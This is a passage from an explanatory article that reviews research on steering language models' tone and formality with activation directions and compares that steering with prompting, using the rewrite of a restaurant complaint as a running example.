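Each prompt specified an event, an outcome and a tone, while the added direction pushed the sentence towards a different tone. GPT-4o compared each steered sentence with a control without knowing which was which. The controls were written with no added direction, a random direction, the direction for a wrong tone or the direction for the opposite tone. GPT-4o judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%), including 158 of 160 for shifts from formal to casual. The good or bad outcome stayed as requested in 98.7% of the steered sentences. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same sentences and chose the steered one in 93.6% of comparisons.

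This is good evidence that the directions can change tone, but the task was easier than rewriting the complaint. Llama wrote new sentences instead of editing existing ones, and the sentiment check would not have detected the loss of "Monday". One steered "casual" sentence contained both "a bit disorganized" and the stiff phrase "it's been noticed that", so steering did not make every phrase casual.

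### Do neurons that track a style also cause it?

A neuron may respond to formal text without making the model write formally. Lai and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama 3 that were among the most active on one style but not on the other. Switching off the formal neurons raised the success rate for rewriting formal text as informal from 11.2% to 13.6%, and switching off the informal ones lowered it to 8.5%. These changes are in the expected direction but small. Switching off either group also made the text less fluent, and the researchers had to change how the model selected words to restore fluency.

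*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared the activity of neurons in GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million weights, on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on GPT-4's imitations of it. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 responded differently to the two. Removing 50 of the neurons with the strongest differences raised the model's style score from 0.793 to 0.997, although removing just one lowered it by 13.4%. If these neurons produced Melville's style, removing all 50 should have made the model's prose less like his.

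The study is too weak to show that such neurons keep a model from writing good prose. It used only three prompts, and its score combined only short words, sentence length and commas. It gives the largest difference between the two sets of texts as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. In a printed sample, the unmodified model came close to reciting Melville's next lines, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean prose closer to Melville's. But the study shows why researchers need to intervene, because more than four fifths of the neurons responded differently to the two sets of texts, and they can't all be style neurons in any useful sense.

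### How much does a formality direction cover?

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, controlled for vocabulary by using words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "straight fire". They split the activations of the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 model into 131,072 features and measured how much more often each feature was active on slang than on literal uses. They found no single feature for slang. When one of the most precise features was active, the word was slang 97% of the time, but the feature was active on only 24% of the slang uses.

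Ten features at layer 20 were among the top 100 in each of English, Hebrew and Russian, compared with an average of 0.74 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Adding the average direction of these ten features made the model's writing less formal in all three languages and in six others not used in the search, including Japanese and Amharic. On a scale from 0 to 1, average formality in those six languages fell from 0.55 with the strongest steering towards formality to 0.25 with the strongest steering towards informality.

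The correlations between the strength of the push and formality were between −0.33 and −0.51, so the push accounted for only about 11% to 26% of the variation between outputs. The push also changed the content. The model continued "Yo, that party was..." with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" under a formal push and with "LIT last night!" under an informal one. Adding details is harmless when continuing an open-ended sentence, but a rewritten complaint should not mention new people. Kialy and colleagues doubt that tone can be cleanly separated from meaning, because people express informality partly through what they choose to say.

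A direction for formal language can also affect images. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used models that generate text and images with the same weights. They computed a direction from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", then added it while one of these models, UniAR, was generating images. This changed how formal the clothes and rooms in the images were, although the pairs contained no clothes or rooms. Zeng and colleagues judged this by eye in one model. If the result holds up, the direction affects more than word choice, and "formal language" is too narrow a name for it.

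### What readers notice

Most of these studies used language models as judges, but a complaint has to sound right to people. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions, using directions computed from Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion.

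Readers perceived five of the six emotions more strongly as the strength of the push increased. The average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 7, while the rating for surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18. Above a strength of about 0.15, which is less than half the maximum, the texts became harder to understand.

When Diallo and colleagues steered towards anger, readers also perceived more disgust and sadness. For most emotions, an automatic classifier detected little besides the intended emotion, so a study without human readers could have missed such side effects. The experiment did not cover formality, but a direction that makes a complaint casual might also make it sound cheerful or rude. Du and colleagues checked only whether the text kept its positive or negative sentiment.

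### Steering or simply asking

The guest in the example asked for a casual version and did not steer the model. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared steering with asking at three levels of detail, inspired by Marr's levels of explanation. For example, the aim at the broadest level might be to make a text more repetitive, at the next level to restate each point in other words, and at the most detailed level to include the exact characters "(i.e.,". The table gives the scores for language features in Gemma 2, from 0 to 4. Each score combines success, fluency and how well the model followed the rest of the instructions.

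| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 1.38 | 1.14 | 0.15 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.72 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Direction from average differences | 2.98 | 2.78 | 0.14 |
| Direction trained for the purpose | 2.82 | 2.16 | 2.00 |

Both kinds of steering did slightly better than the instruction for the general aim. When the task required exact words, the simple direction was no better than doing nothing, while the instruction worked well. Prompting did better overall. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar split, using its own scale. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. On imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Steering could supply the casual tone the guest wants, but the text must also keep "7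 to 8", and an instruction is better suited to that.

Prompting may work better than ordinary steering partly because it affects some words more than others. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answers through a model with and without the instruction that had produced them, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction had changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. In the complaint, the change might be large where the model chooses "table" and small at "Monday".

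They then built a method that sets the strength at each token from the activations $A$ themselves:

$$A' = A + \alpha\,\max(0,\; A\cdot w + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the direction, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and training finds $w$ and $b$. If $b$ is −1, a token with $A \cdot w = 3$ gets a push of 2 and a token with $A \cdot w = 0.5$ gets none. This method did better than existing steering methods and compared well with prompting in two of three tests. But it learned from answers the model wrote in response to instructions, so it depends on prompting working first.

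Steering and prompting may also be more alike than they look. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, changing the representation of one token can have the same effect on a part of the attention step as adding a word to the prompt. Like steering, the word "casual" in the guest's request affects the rewrite by changing activations.

### Does the mathematics suffice?

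Repeating a model's full calculation with the same random choices reproduces its rewrite of a text exactly, but none of the numbers in the calculation is labelled as tone. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) had to add labels to steer Llama 3.1 towards Shakespearean English. They marked prompts as Shakespearean or not, and trained a small program to predict the label from the model's activations. They steered the model using the direction to which the program's predictions were most sensitive. Their method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept.

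A direction found in this way is as mathematical as the rest of the network, but the labels identify it as a direction for style. When Du and colleagues applied the same formulas to shuffled labels, they still got directions, but erasing those directions hardly affected tone.

A program can supply the labels, as GPT-4o did for those 3,536 texts, but that doesn't make mathematics enough on its own. GPT-4o learned what counts as casual largely from people's writing, and the researchers still had a person check a sample. Whether a text is casual depends on how readers take it, so without their judgements a researcher could not tell a direction for casual writing from one for short words.

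Even a well-labelled direction does not fully explain why a model favours a particular word. Suppose that after "our Monday" the model gives "reservation" a score of 2, "table" 1.5 and "booking" 1.3, and that a push towards casual writing changes these to 1, 2.5 and 2.2. The direction explains why "table" overtook "reservation". But "table" already scored higher than "booking" before the push, so its lead over that word needs another explanation. To find it, a researcher would have to trace how the model used the rest of the prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results from such tracing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
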